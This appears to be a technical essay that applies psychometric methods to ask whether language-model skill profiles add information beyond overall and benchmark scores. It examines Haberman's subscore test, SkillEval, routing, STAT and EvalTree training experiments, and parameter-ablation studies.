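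Of the six benchmarks, GSM8K was the one the general factor explained least well. Its correlation with the factor (its *loading*) was 0.771, so the factor accounts for 59% (0.771 squared) of the variation in GSM8K ability. The highest share was 93%, for the pronoun test. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also concludes that most benchmarks measure a similar property, "possibly excluding GSM8K". This might mean that mathematical ability is partly separate from general ability. However, GSM8K was the only one of the six that wasn't multiple-choice, so the difference may be due to the format.

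A later analysis used harder benchmarks, including the level-5 problems from MATH. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, tested six possible explanations for the correlations between items, using the answers of more than 4,000 models. They measured how well three of these predicted held-out answers as follows:

| Abilities assumed for each model | AUC |
|---|---|
| One general ability | 0.90 |
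| A separate ability for each benchmark, all unrelated | 0.95 |
| A general ability plus a separate one for each benchmark | 0.95 |

The AUC is the chance that a method gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Hardy and colleagues prefer the third explanation because it also accounts for the correlations between benchmarks. The table shows that predictions are better when they use a model's ability on the particular benchmark as well as its general ability.

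The researchers also randomly reassigned the items to benchmarks. The more flexible explanations still fitted the answers well, so an item's benchmark only partly predicts which other items it resembles. Some pairs of items remained correlated under every explanation. Skills shared across benchmarks could cause this, but so could quirks of the evaluation that affect many items in the same way.

### Do leading models follow the same pattern?

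The share of variation that a general factor explains depends on which models are compared. Suppose general ability has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across thousands of models, and each model's fractions score differs from its general ability with a standard deviation of 5 points. The variances are then 400 and 25, so general ability accounts for 400/425, or 94%, of the variation in fractions scores.

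Among only a few leading models, general ability might vary by just 2 points. If their particular strengths in fractions still vary by 5 points, general ability accounts for 4/29, or 14%, of the variation. Their strengths haven't changed, but their general ability is too similar to explain much of the difference between them.

The models in these studies vary widely in strength, partly because they vary in size. Hardy and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in a model's number of parameters went with a rise of 1.05 in general ability, on the scale of their estimates, but only 0.13 in the part of MATH ability that general ability didn't explain. The second figure was also unstable. Training choices, such as whether developers had tuned a model for chat, had much more consistent effects on this MATH-specific part. Much of the general factor may therefore come from comparing small models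 with large ones, which is of little use to someone choosing between two large ones.

The rankings fit this explanation. Hardy and colleagues' ranking by general ability correlated at 0.86 with the ranking by average score, but only one of the models in the top 1% by average score was also in the top 1% by general ability. Some of the changes at the top may come from errors in the ability estimates or from the adjustments they include for things such as who uploaded a model.

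Another reason to be careful with the 79% figure is that many of the models are modified versions of one another. Kipnis and colleagues compare the extreme case to giving a test to several batches of clones. Thousands of models therefore provide much less independent evidence than thousands of people would.

None of this proves that leading models have different skill profiles. As models near the maximum score on a benchmark, differences in their particular strengths must also shrink, because there are few errors left to differ on. A general factor across thousands of models doesn't show whether the leading ones have different profiles.

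### Haberman's test

People who design educational tests have faced the same question for decades. They call a score for part of a test a *subscore*, and they want to know when it's worth reporting beside the overall score. In 2008 the statistician Shelby Haberman proposed a way to decide this, which many of them now use.

The test starts from the idea of a *true score*, the average that someone would get over a very large number of equivalent tests. The observed score differs from it by chance. A score's *reliability* is the correlation we would expect between observed scores on two equivalent tests. It also equals the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from real differences between test-takers:

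$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance of true scores}}{\text{variance of true scores} + \text{variance of errors}} .$$

A reliability of 1 means that chance plays no part, and 0 means that the scores are pure noise.

Haberman compares how well the observed subscore and the overall score predict the true subscore. The observed subscore measures the specific skill but often uses few items. The overall score measures a broader ability more precisely, so it can be the better predictor if that ability and the skill are closely related.

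To compare them, we calculate what share of the variation in true subscores each can predict. For the observed subscore, this share is simply its reliability, $r_S$. For the overall score, it is the overall score's reliability, $r_X$, multiplied by the square of $\rho$, the correlation between the true subscore and the true overall score. The subscore adds value if

$$r_S > r_X\,\rho^2 .$$

Suppose a fractions score has a reliability of 0.70, the overall score has a reliability of 0.95, and the true overall score has a correlation of 0.9 with the true fractions score. The fractions score can then predict 70% of the variation in true fractions scores, while the overall score can predict 0.95 × 0.9² ≈ 77%. The overall score is therefore a better predictor of how good a test-taker is at fractions than the fractions score.

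More items would help. If we make a test $k$ times as long with similar items, its reliability rises from $r$ to

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r} .$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. Haberman, Sinharay and colleagues illustrate it in *Subscores* with items that each have a reliability of 0.15. Ten such items together would have a reliability of 0.64, and 40 would have 0.88. For the fractions score to reach 0.77, $k$ must be about 1.43, so the test needs 43% more fractions items if the figures for the overall score stay the same. A test with 20 fractions items would need 29.

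A subscore that fails Haberman's test predicts the true subscore no better than the overall score does, but it can still contain useful information. In the fractions example, the best weighted average of the two scores would predict about 85% of the variation in true fractions scores, if the errors in the two scores are unrelated. That is more than either score predicts alone.

### How often do subscores pass?

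*An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011) analyzes a test for future primary-school teachers in the United States that has four subscores with 30 items each. The table shows how much of the variation in each true subscore the different scores can predict.

| Subject | Subscore | Overall score | Both combined | Does the subscore pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language arts and reading | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.80 | No |
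| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 | Yes |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.79 | No |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 | No |

Only mathematics passes, although the combined score is better than either single score in every subject.

The estimate of a candidate's true mathematics score can depend heavily on which observed scores it uses. Suppose a candidate called Mary gets 12 out of 30 in mathematics, where the average is 19.4, but her overall score is close to average. The estimate of her true mathematics score is 13.1 based on her mathematics score, 18.3 based on her overall score, and 14.4 based on both.

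The researchers also used the real answers to show what happens with fewer items. They divided the mathematics and science items into three forms of similar difficulty, each with ten items per subject. Of the 6,035 people in the lowest group for science on the first form, 34% were above the cut-off for that group on the second form and 49% were above it on the third. Many of them would have received extra science lessons because of bad luck on ten questions. The total for mathematics and science together was a better guide to science than the science score was, since the first form's science score had a correlation of 0.50 with the second form's total and 0.42 with its science score.

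*When Can Subscores Be Expected To Have Added Value* (Sinharay, 2010) applied Haberman's test to the subscores of 25 educational tests. No subscore passed in 16 of them, and only some passed in the other nine, although those nine all averaged at least 24 items per subscore. Simulations suggested that to pass, a subscore needs roughly 20 items and a correlation with the other subscores below about 0.85 after correcting for measurement error.

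The picture was similar on two professional exams. Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore’s Value*, list 12 subscores from an exam for trainee doctors and another for public health workers, and four of the 12 pass. They also offer a shortcut for people who are still planning a test. The subscore should add value if

$$1.15 + 0.51\,r_1 - 0.67\,r_2 > 1 ,$$

where $r_1$ is its reliability and $r_2$ is its correlation with the rest of the test, corrected for measurement error. If we take $r_2$ to be 0.9 in the fractions example, the formula gives 0.90, close to the exact ratio of 0.70/0.77 = 0.91.

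The skills that experts list for a test don't always show up as separate abilities in the answers. According to Sinharay and colleagues, a committee identified seven areas of performance for a test of information and communication technology, but factor analysis found only one factor, and the test's makers now report only an overall score. They warn that many subscores come from tests designed to measure one ability, so there is little reason to expect the answers to show several. Most mathematics benchmarks for language models weren't designed to separate skills either.

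### Would skill scores for language models pass?

Benchmark designers often report subscores. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, records them for 363 of the 454 entries it classified. But no published study seems to have applied Haberman's test to language models, although the test needs only their answers to individual items.

The test should in one respect be easier to pass for language models than for people, because a model can answer hundreds of questions for every skill, while a person can answer only so many in an afternoon. If enough suitable items exist, reliability needn't be an obstacle, and the result depends on how distinct the skills are.

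The result also depends on which models we compare, because that choice affects both reliability and the correlation between scores. The next table continues the example of general ability and fractions. It assumes that models solve about 60% of the items, that the fractions score uses 50 of them, and that the overall score uses 500 and measures general ability.

| | Thousands of models | A few leading models |
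|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of general ability | 20 points | 2 points |
| Standard deviation of particular strength in fractions | 5 points | 5 points |
| Reliability of the overall score | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| Share of variation in true fractions scores predicted by the overall score | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Share predicted by the fractions score (its reliability) | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Does the fractions score pass? | No | Yes |

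The same 50 items give a worthless subscore for the first group and a useful one for the second. This is another reason results from large leaderboards may not apply to the best models.

However, a score with a reliability of 0.38 is still a poor measurement, and it passes only because the overall score is an even worse guide. Feinberg and Wainer require a subscore to be reliable enough to use and to contain information the rest of the test doesn't. The fractions score meets the second requirement for the leading models, but it would need about 330 items to reach a reliability of 0.80.

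Applying the test to a few leading models would also be difficult. *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) points out that Haberman's method uses estimates from a sample of test-takers and doesn't allow for the uncertainty in those estimates. Educational tests usually have thousands of test-takers, but there may be only ten or twenty leading models, so the estimated correlations could be far from the true ones.

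The closest thing to an application of the test is a Stanford student project by Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE’s Multiple-Choice Subset*. They analyzed 29 models' answers to 428 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions from many fields. The models included Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Their estimated ability in mathematics correlated at 0.81 with their overall ability, the lowest correlation among the four subjects with at least 50 questions. The students conclude that subject scores add little.

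That conclusion doesn't follow from the correlation. If the errors in two scores are unrelated, a subscore meets Haberman's condition when its reliability is higher than its observed correlation with the overall score. A mathematics score would need a reliability of about 0.81. The true threshold is somewhat lower, because the overall score includes the mathematics questions, so chance errors on them affect both scores and raise the correlation.

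The project doesn't test whether the mathematics score is that reliable. Its main evidence for a single ability is a coefficient called omega, which was 0.998 out of a possible 1. But the students calculated omega from a statistical model that assumes a single ability, so it would be close to 1 for any long test whose items that model rates as informative. Under that assumption, omega measures reliability. Its values for single subjects were between 0.936 and 0.994, and if they were accurate, the mathematics score would easily be reliable enough. They are probably too high, because they come from only 29 language models and assume a single ability, so the data don't support a firm conclusion either way.

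The students did find more direct evidence against the subject labels. After they removed the general factor, two questions from the same subject were no more correlated than two from different subjects. With so few models, though, this check could easily miss moderate differences.

### How SkillEval estimates skills

SkillEval provides the most informative test of a skill profile, using about 36 million answers from 3,811 models to 9,523 items. The items come from MATH and from benchmarks of difficult science questions, varied reasoning puzzles, reasoning about long stories, and following instructions.

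As in DINA, a Q-matrix records which of 100 skills each item needs. But mastery is a level between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no, and a small neural network replaces the rule that a solver must have every skill. The predicted probability that model $i$ solves item $j$ is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(f(a_j(\boldsymbol{\theta}_i - \mathbf{d}_j)\odot \mathbf{q}_j)\big) .$$

Here is the calculation in steps:

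1. For each skill, subtract the item's difficulty, $\mathbf{d}_j$, from the model's mastery, $\boldsymbol{\theta}_i$.
2. Multiply all the differences by the item's discrimination, $a_j$.
3. Multiply each result by the entry in the item's Q-matrix row, $\mathbf{q}_j$, which sets it to 0 for every skill the item doesn't need.
4. Put the results through the neural network, $f$, and convert its output to a probability with the S-shaped function $\sigma$.

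The network can't use negative weights, so higher mastery of a skill never lowers the predicted chance of success. A second part of the program estimates each item's difficulty and discrimination from its text, so SkillEval can make predictions about items that no model has answered. Arda and colleagues trained it on 7,618 items and held out the other 1,905.

Arda and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between training runs, but every run used the same answers and the same Q-matrix, so the correlation does not measure reliability in Haberman's sense. An error due to an unlucky choice of items would appear in every run.

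Another of their experiments roughly shows how much the profiles depend on the items. They estimated the profiles of 200 new models from a random sample of each model's answers, then compared them with profiles based on all 7,618 answers. The average correlation for a skill was 0.45 with 100 answers and 0.57 with 500. It rose to 0.66 with 500 answers when the program chose the most informative items. An evaluation with a few hundred items would therefore produce quite different profiles depending on which items it included, even though retraining on the same items would barely change them.

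### Do the profiles predict new answers?

SkillEval's predictions of models' scores on the held-out items correlated strongly with their actual scores, at 0.989 across all five benchmarks and 0.977 for MATH alone. This is little evidence for skill profiles, since a method that estimated only each model's overall strength could also predict which models score well.

A more relevant result is that, across the skills within each model, estimated mastery had an average correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on held-out items. As with the skill-slices, though, the correlation could be high just because some skills are easier than others for nearly every model.

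The experiment with 200 new models helps to check this. The program assigned each new model the average profile before processing any of its answers. At that point, the AUC for predicting which held-out items a typical model would solve was 0.682. It rose only to 0.693 after the program had processed all 7,618 of the model's answers, so a model's own profile was hardly better for prediction than the average profile.

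Using the model's own answers cut the average error in predicted benchmark scores from 9.5 percentage points with no answers to 4.2 with all of them. So the answers helped a good deal in predicting how strong a model was on each benchmark, but very little in predicting which items within the test set it would get right.

The change in AUC may be small because an item's difficulty matters far more than a model's particular strengths. SkillEval also has to estimate the difficulty of new items from their text, and errors in these estimates may hide some of the effect of skills. We can't determine from the change in AUC alone how much is due to the models and how much to the method.

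### Removing overall, benchmark and topic scores

Arda and colleagues also tested directly whether mastery adds information to simpler scores. For each skill, they took each model's estimated mastery and its accuracy on the held-out items for that skill, and removed from both the part they could predict from the model's overall accuracy on the training items. If the remaining parts are still correlated across models, mastery contains information that overall accuracy doesn't.

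They also ran a placebo test by shuffling the skill labels of the held-out items within each benchmark, so that a label such as "quadratics" was attached to random MATH items. They then repeated the main analysis with more detailed scores instead of overall accuracy. The table gives the average correlation over the 41 skills with at least ten held-out items.

| Accuracy removed | Correlation with correct labels | Correlation with shuffled labels |
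|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| On each of the five benchmarks | 0.135 | −0.02 |
| On each of the 38 subtasks | 0.021 | Not reported |

In the first row, the correlation is 0.35 with the correct labels and 0.22 with the wrong ones. The wrong labels still give a correlation because mastery of a MATH skill also indicates how good a model is at MATH in general. Most of the 0.35 therefore reflects differences between benchmarks.

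With those differences removed, in the second row, the placebo correlation falls to about zero, while the correlation for mastery is still 0.135. This is the best evidence that SkillEval's profiles contain information beyond benchmark scores. But the effect is small, since mastery accounts for only about 2% of the remaining variation in accuracy on the held-out items (0.135² ≈ 0.02).

In the third row, the skill profile adds even less. It barely improves predictions of a model's accuracy on new items once we know how well the model did on each subtask. Subtasks are the sections into which the benchmarks already divide their items, and for MATH they are probably its seven subjects.

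The results support critics of current benchmarks who say that an overall score is too coarse, since scores for benchmarks and their sections contain information that the overall score leaves out. But the results don't show that topic scores are too coarse. Judging by this analysis, topic scores contain nearly all the information in a SkillEval profile, and computing them doesn't require a Q-matrix or a neural network.

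### How strong is the evidence against skill profiles?

Noise probably made the correlations smaller. Suppose that, after controlling for subtask accuracy, models' true success rates on a skill have a standard deviation of 5 points. With only ten held-out items, chance adds an error with a standard deviation of about 15 points. Even a perfect estimate of mastery would then correlate at only about 0.31 with the observed accuracy. Dividing by 0.31 to correct for this raises the correlation of 0.021 to only about 0.07. Skills with more held-out items would need a smaller correction. Errors in the mastery estimates also lower the correlation, but nobody has measured by how much.

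The other 59 skills had too few held-out items to include, and these were the rarer skills that topic scores are most likely to hide. An average over 41 skills could also hide a few for which the profile adds a lot. The average draws on all five benchmarks, so the result may not hold for mathematics alone.

The labels are a more serious limitation, because the prompt that asked GPT-4o mini to name an item's skills included the name of the item's subtask. A problem headed "algebra" was probably more likely to receive labels that sound like algebra. The prompt also banned very common skills, which favoured topic-like labels.

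If nearly all the items for a skill come from one subtask, mastery of that skill and accuracy on the subtask are almost the same measurement. Controlling for one removes most of the variation in the other, so the remaining correlation will be close to zero whether or not the skill is real. SkillEval's results are therefore good evidence that this list of skills adds little to topic scores, but much weaker evidence about skills that cut across topics, because the list contains few of them.

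The choice of models also matters. The 3,811 models were openly available and varied widely in strength, and the strongest had 78 billion parameters. A skill score that adds nothing across that range could still distinguish two leading models, as in the fractions example. Repeating the analysis on models of similar strength would test this, but the researchers report no such comparison.

Arda and colleagues also varied the number of skills, which barely changed the accuracy of predictions. The AUC for held-out items was 0.720 with both 50 and 500 skills, and between 0.716 and 0.721 for the five sizes in between. If narrower skills captured real differences between models, predictions should have improved as the list was split more finely. Choosing a model for each item, however, worked slightly better with more skills.

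These figures come from single training runs, so the small differences between them mean little. The 500-skill list also has far fewer items per skill, and the extra noise could cancel out a real benefit. The program produced every list by grouping the same 13,276 labels, so the longer lists only divide the same topic-like material more finely. Comparing them can't show whether 50 skills chosen differently would have predicted the answers better.

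## Does acting on a skill profile bring the results it predicts?

Estimated mastery can correlate with accuracy on new items only because some models are better at everything. An intervention is a stronger test because it changes one thing about a single model, so differences between models can't explain which answers change.

For example, if the researchers correctly diagnosed the pupil who wrote down the carry and dropped the units digit, learning the right rule should remove many of his errors in addition, multiplication and word problems, but not fix his other faults in multiplication. If his teacher was right that he was bad at word problems, practising them should help.

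Suppose a profile lists fractions as a language model's weakness. We train one copy of the model on fractions problems and another on the same number of ordinary problems. The table shows invented results for two cases.

| | Fractions items | Other items |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 70% |
| After ordinary training | 54% | 73% |
| After fractions training, if the profile is right | 65% | 72% |
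| After fractions training, if the problems are just better practice | 60% | 79% |

The fractions score rises in both cases, so that rise alone proves little. A better measure is

$$D = (T_s - C_s) - (T_o - C_o) ,$$

where $T$ and $C$ are the scores after targeted and ordinary training, $s$ stands for the items that need the skill, and $o$ for the others. $D$ is 12 points in the first case and 0 in the second. Subtracting the results of ordinary training matters because a weak skill has more room to improve, so almost any training may raise it more than a strong one.

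A profile can be correct even when $D$ is 0. Most mathematics involves some arithmetic, so fixing a real weakness in arithmetic could improve nearly all scores.

### Choosing a model for each item

The easiest way to act on a set of profiles is *routing*, which means sending each item to the model that seems best at the skills the item requires. Arda and colleagues used SkillEval to route 1,905 held-out items among its 3,811 models, sending each item to the model with the highest predicted chance of success.

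They compared it with the model that had the highest accuracy on the training items. They also tried a router that used a single ability score for each model, estimated with item response theory, so it always picked the same model.

| Benchmark | Items | Most accurate model | Model with the highest ability score | Chosen by skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 264 | 37.5% | 53.0% | 54.2% |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 1,159 | 71.6% | 69.0% | 73.5% |
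| GPQA (science) | 246 | 37.0% | 40.2% | 40.7% |
| MuSR (long stories) | 136 | 52.9% | 41.9% | 54.4% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 100 | 81.0% | 68.0% | 82.0% |
| All | 1,905 | 61.6% | 61.1% | 65.7% |

If the skill labels only marked which problems were harder, they would give no basis for sending different problems to different models, and the router should score no higher than one good model. It beat both single models by at least four points (more than three standard errors), so the profiles contain information beyond difficulty.

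But they may carry little information beyond which benchmark an item came from. On MATH, the router scored 16.7 points higher than the most accurate model, but always using the model with the highest ability score gave 15.5 of those points without any skill information. The remaining 1.2 points amount to about three of the 264 items. The most accurate model was also a weak baseline for mathematics, because about 60% of the training items came from BBH and it was therefore chosen mainly for its accuracy on puzzles.

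Using the better of these two models for each benchmark would have given about 64.1% correct answers overall. The skill router beat this rule by about 1.5 points, or 1.4 standard errors. The rule has a slight advantage because I picked the better model from the test results, but the comparison still suggests that any effect of skills within a benchmark is small.

Another router found the ten training items worded most like the new one and picked the model that had solved the most of them. It scored 62.1%. With only ten items, many of the 3,811 models must have tied for first place, so this router was a weak competitor, and its score is limited evidence that skill labels work better than similar wording.

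A harder test is whether skills learned on some benchmarks help to choose models on others. Arda and colleagues retrained SkillEval without MuSR and IFEval, then used it to choose a model for each item in those two benchmarks. On MuSR it scored 47.0%, almost the same as the single strongest model (46.7%). On IFEval it scored 41.0%, below choosing a model at random (43.7%) and far below the strongest model (73.1%). About 23% of the IFEval items involved a skill with no training items, which explains some of the failure but probably not all of it.

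Routing can still save money, even if the labels name topics rather than skills. When the router picked the cheapest model with a predicted chance of success above 95%, it beat the strongest model by 3.7 points while using 37% as much computation.

### When a small model beats the strongest one

Arda and colleagues also report that on 723 of the 1,905 items (38%), at least one model with at most 13 billion parameters was right when the strongest model was wrong. They take this as a sign of how much choosing a model for each item could help.

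At least one small model succeeded on each of 99% of the 732 items that the strongest model failed. This includes 156 of the 165 failures on MATH and all of the failures outside it. The 38% is therefore almost exactly the strongest model's error rate, and it would have been about the same for any model with that accuracy.

With thousands of candidates, chance alone produces many such cases. If 20 models guess at random on a question with four options, at least one will be right 99.7% of the time. MATH isn't multiple choice, but if 1,000 models each had an independent 1% chance of solving an item, at least one would almost certainly succeed. Real models make related errors, so the true probability is lower, although having so many models raises it.

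A router can't exploit a lucky success, because nobody can predict which small model will have one. The finding would mean more if the same small model also beat the strongest model on other items that need the same skill.

### Training on the missing skills

Arda and colleagues mention fine-tuning on particular skills as a way to test cause and effect, but they didn't try it. He, Panigrahi and colleagues (2025), in *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training*, trained three small models on their own weaknesses. They call the method STAT, and it has three stages:

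1. The model answers 1,000 MATH problems, and a second model scores each step of its solutions. Problems with low-scoring steps count as difficult.
2. GPT-4o mini reads the model's solutions to 500 difficult problems and names two or three missing skills for each, using the list of skills by Didolkar and colleagues.
3. For each missing skill, a program picks five MATH training problems that need it. In a second version, GPT-4o mini writes new problems instead, and the researchers keep those on which at least two of its three solutions agree.

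One problem shows how this differs from training on similar topics. The ellipse *kx*² + *y*² = 1, with *k* > 1, has two foci, and a circle through both of them touches the ellipse at two points on the *x*-axis. The task is to find *k*. The model correctly reached the equation √(*k* − 1)/√*k* = 1/√*k*, which gives *k* = 2, but then simplified it wrongly and concluded that *k* could have any value. A search for similar problems would return more ellipse problems, whereas GPT-4o mini identified the missing skill as solving equations.

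He et al. compared STAT with several other ways of choosing the training data, each using 9,500 problem-solution pairs. The table shows accuracy on MATH after training.

| Training data | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 44.0% | 26.0% | 55.8% |
| MATH training problems | 45.2% | 27.8% | 56.6% |
| Only levels 4 and 5 | 45.6% | 28.4% | 56.7% |
| Problems similar to the difficult ones | 46.0% | 27.4% | 57.5% |
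| Problems for the missing skills (STAT) | 51.5% | 32.4% | 58.4% |
| New problems based on similar ones | 48.8% | 28.4% | 56.4% |
| New problems for the missing skills (STAT) | 50.2% | 34.5% | 59.4% |

Difficulty alone doesn't explain STAT's gains. If the skill labels only marked harder problems, training on levels 4 and 5 should have worked about as well, but it helped much less. The rows for similar problems also rule out the idea that any problems resembling the model's failures would be enough. The version of STAT that selects existing problems draws on the same pool as the ordinary training, so it didn't benefit from new material.

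STAT's advantage over choosing similar problems varies a lot between models. With existing problems, it was 5.5 and 5.0 points for the two Llama models but only 0.9 for Qwen. He and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so we don't know how much of this variation is due to chance.

Adding a round of reinforcement learning to every method narrowed the lead of the better STAT version over the best alternative from 2.7 to 1.8 points for Llama 3B, from 6.1 to 2.4 for Llama 1B, and from 1.9 to 1.2 for Qwen. Developers now commonly use reinforcement learning to train models in mathematics, so the smaller figures probably better indicate how much STAT would add.

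### Did the gains fall on the targeted skills?

For Llama 1B, He and colleagues measured accuracy on the ten skills it most often lacked. STAT beat the alternatives on nearly all ten and raised accuracy by more than 10 points on five. But He and colleagues don't report gains on skills STAT didn't target, so we can't calculate $D$. The model's accuracy on the whole of MATH rose by 6.4 or 8.5 points, depending on the version of STAT, so the gains above 10 points could come from a fairly even improvement across the benchmark.

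The results by subject don't settle whether STAT's gains come from targeting the skills a model lacks. STAT helped Llama 1B most in the three algebra subjects, and He and colleagues say this confirms that it targets the model's missing skills, which are mostly algebraic. However, their method classed between 90% and 99% of the problems as difficult for this model in each of the five subjects with clear figures, including geometry and precalculus. Because the model is weak in almost every area, its results are poor evidence about the effect of targeting particular skills.

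The three models also lacked many of the same skills, especially solving equations and basic arithmetic. These skills are useful in much of MATH, so STAT may work because it gives every model more practice in basic algebra. Training each model on problems based on another model's profile would test this. If Llama improved as much with Qwen's profile as with its own, the benefit would come from generally useful problems and not from an accurate diagnosis.

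The diagnoses may be unreliable. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet named only 43% of the missing skills that GPT-4o mini had named for the same solutions. When GPT-4o mini checked its own choices, it accepted 70% of them. Some of the disagreement may come from overlap between skills on the list. Still, training on these labels improved the models, which suggests that the exact diagnosis may not matter much.

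I think STAT is good evidence that skill labels can help choose training problems, but weaker evidence that a model's skill profile correctly identifies its weaknesses.

### Writing problems for weak branches

Zeng and colleagues ran a similar experiment with EvalTree, which finds weaknesses by sorting items into a tree. They used 4,000 MATH items to find the weaknesses of Llama 3.1 8B and kept 1,000 for testing. GPT-4o mini then wrote new training problems, each based on five random example problems and a description of one weakness. For comparison, it wrote the same number of problems from a general description of the abilities that MATH tests.

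Training on problems that targeted the weaknesses raised accuracy 2.5 times as much as training on the general problems. Zeng and colleagues repeated the training five times with different random seeds, so this result is less likely than STAT's to be due to one lucky run. The new problems worked slightly better than real MATH problems taken from the 4,000.

Using weaknesses found by two other methods led to smaller gains, so giving GPT-4o mini a list of specific weaknesses doesn't fully explain EvalTree's result. But EvalTree's descriptions are generally narrower than the other methods', and narrower instructions may simply lead to more varied problems.

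The model trained on EvalTree's weak branches may also have beaten the one trained on general problems because its training problems were harder. Weak branches tend to be hard topics. In one profile of Llama 3.1 8B, they include polynomial equations with complex roots, where the model solved 17% of the test items, and recursive sequences, where it solved 25%. None of the comparisons used equally hard problems from other branches. STAT's poor results with level-4 and level-5 problems make this explanation less likely, but those results came from smaller models and existing problems.

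The reported gain is for all 1,000 test items together, so it doesn't show whether the model improved most on its weak branches. Problems written for the model's strengths, which EvalTree can also list, would make a good comparison because they would be just as specific. If they helped as much as the problems written for its weaknesses, the diagnosis would be irrelevant to the gain.

### Disabling an ability

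Researchers can also damage a skill, rather than strengthen it, and see which scores fall. *Benchmark Profiling* (Kim, Shim and colleagues, 2025) did this for ten broad abilities, including quantitative reasoning, deductive reasoning and long-term knowledge. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each ability. Ten volunteers matched a sample of the questions to the intended ability 92% of the time.

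The researchers then looked for the parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that mattered most for each set of questions. If $L$ is the model's error on a set and $\theta_j$ is one parameter, its importance is

$$I_j = \left| \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_j}\,\theta_j \right| .$$

This estimates how much the error would change if the parameter were 0. For each ability, Kim and colleagues set to 0 about the most important 1% of parameters in the layers that process each token separately. They left the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, unchanged. Disabling parameters in those layers as well severely damaged the model and lowered its GSM8K score from 77% to about 10%.

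For each benchmark, they calculated what share of its score above chance the model lost. The table shows five of the ten abilities for Llama 3.1 8B. HumanEval and MBPP are coding tests.

| Ability disabled | Loss on GSM8K | Loss on HumanEval | Loss on MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term knowledge | 9.1% | 26.6% | 10.9% |
| Relationships between things in a text | 8.7% | 32.8% | 12.2% |
| Deductive reasoning | 7.5% | 4.7% | 9.2% |
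| Quantitative reasoning | 6.0% | 22.7% | 11.2% |
| Temporal reasoning | 4.4% | 24.3% | 12.2% |

Of the ten abilities, quantitative reasoning tied for sixth in how much disabling it lowered performance on GSM8K. It should have ranked first if the method had isolated quantitative reasoning. Kim and colleagues conclude that GSM8K depends more on knowledge and on understanding relationships than on quantitative reasoning, and that labels such as "math" don't fully describe what a benchmark measures.

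Word problems require more than calculation. In one example from the paper, a woman works eight hours a day and walks for five minutes in each of those hours. The problem is to find how many minutes she walks in five days, and the answer is 200. A damaged model multiplied the 480 minutes in her working day by 5, then by 5 again, and answered 12,000. Its multiplications were correct, but they did not match how the numbers in the problem were related.

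Even so, the result is hard to accept as a fact about GSM8K. The quantitative reasoning questions were also short word problems that required arithmetic, so the parameters that matter most for them should matter a great deal for GSM8K too.

The differences are also small. Disabling long-term knowledge lowered the GSM8K score by about 2.4 points more than disabling quantitative reasoning did, which is roughly two standard errors. The paper's figures differ from each other by a similar amount. One table implies that disabling quantitative reasoning lowered the score by 4.6 points, and another implies 3.1.

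General damage to the model would explain much of the pattern. If the ability labels meant nothing and some benchmarks were more fragile than others, the same benchmarks would have the largest losses whichever ability the researchers disabled. One of the two coding benchmarks did have the largest loss for all ten abilities. Kim and colleagues interpret this as evidence that coding needs many abilities at once, but code may be easier to disrupt because one wrong symbol can make a program fail.

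They don't report what happens when they disable the same number of randomly chosen parameters, which would show how much of each loss is general damage. They also don't report whether disabling quantitative reasoning hurts the model more on the quantitative questions than on the other nine sets.
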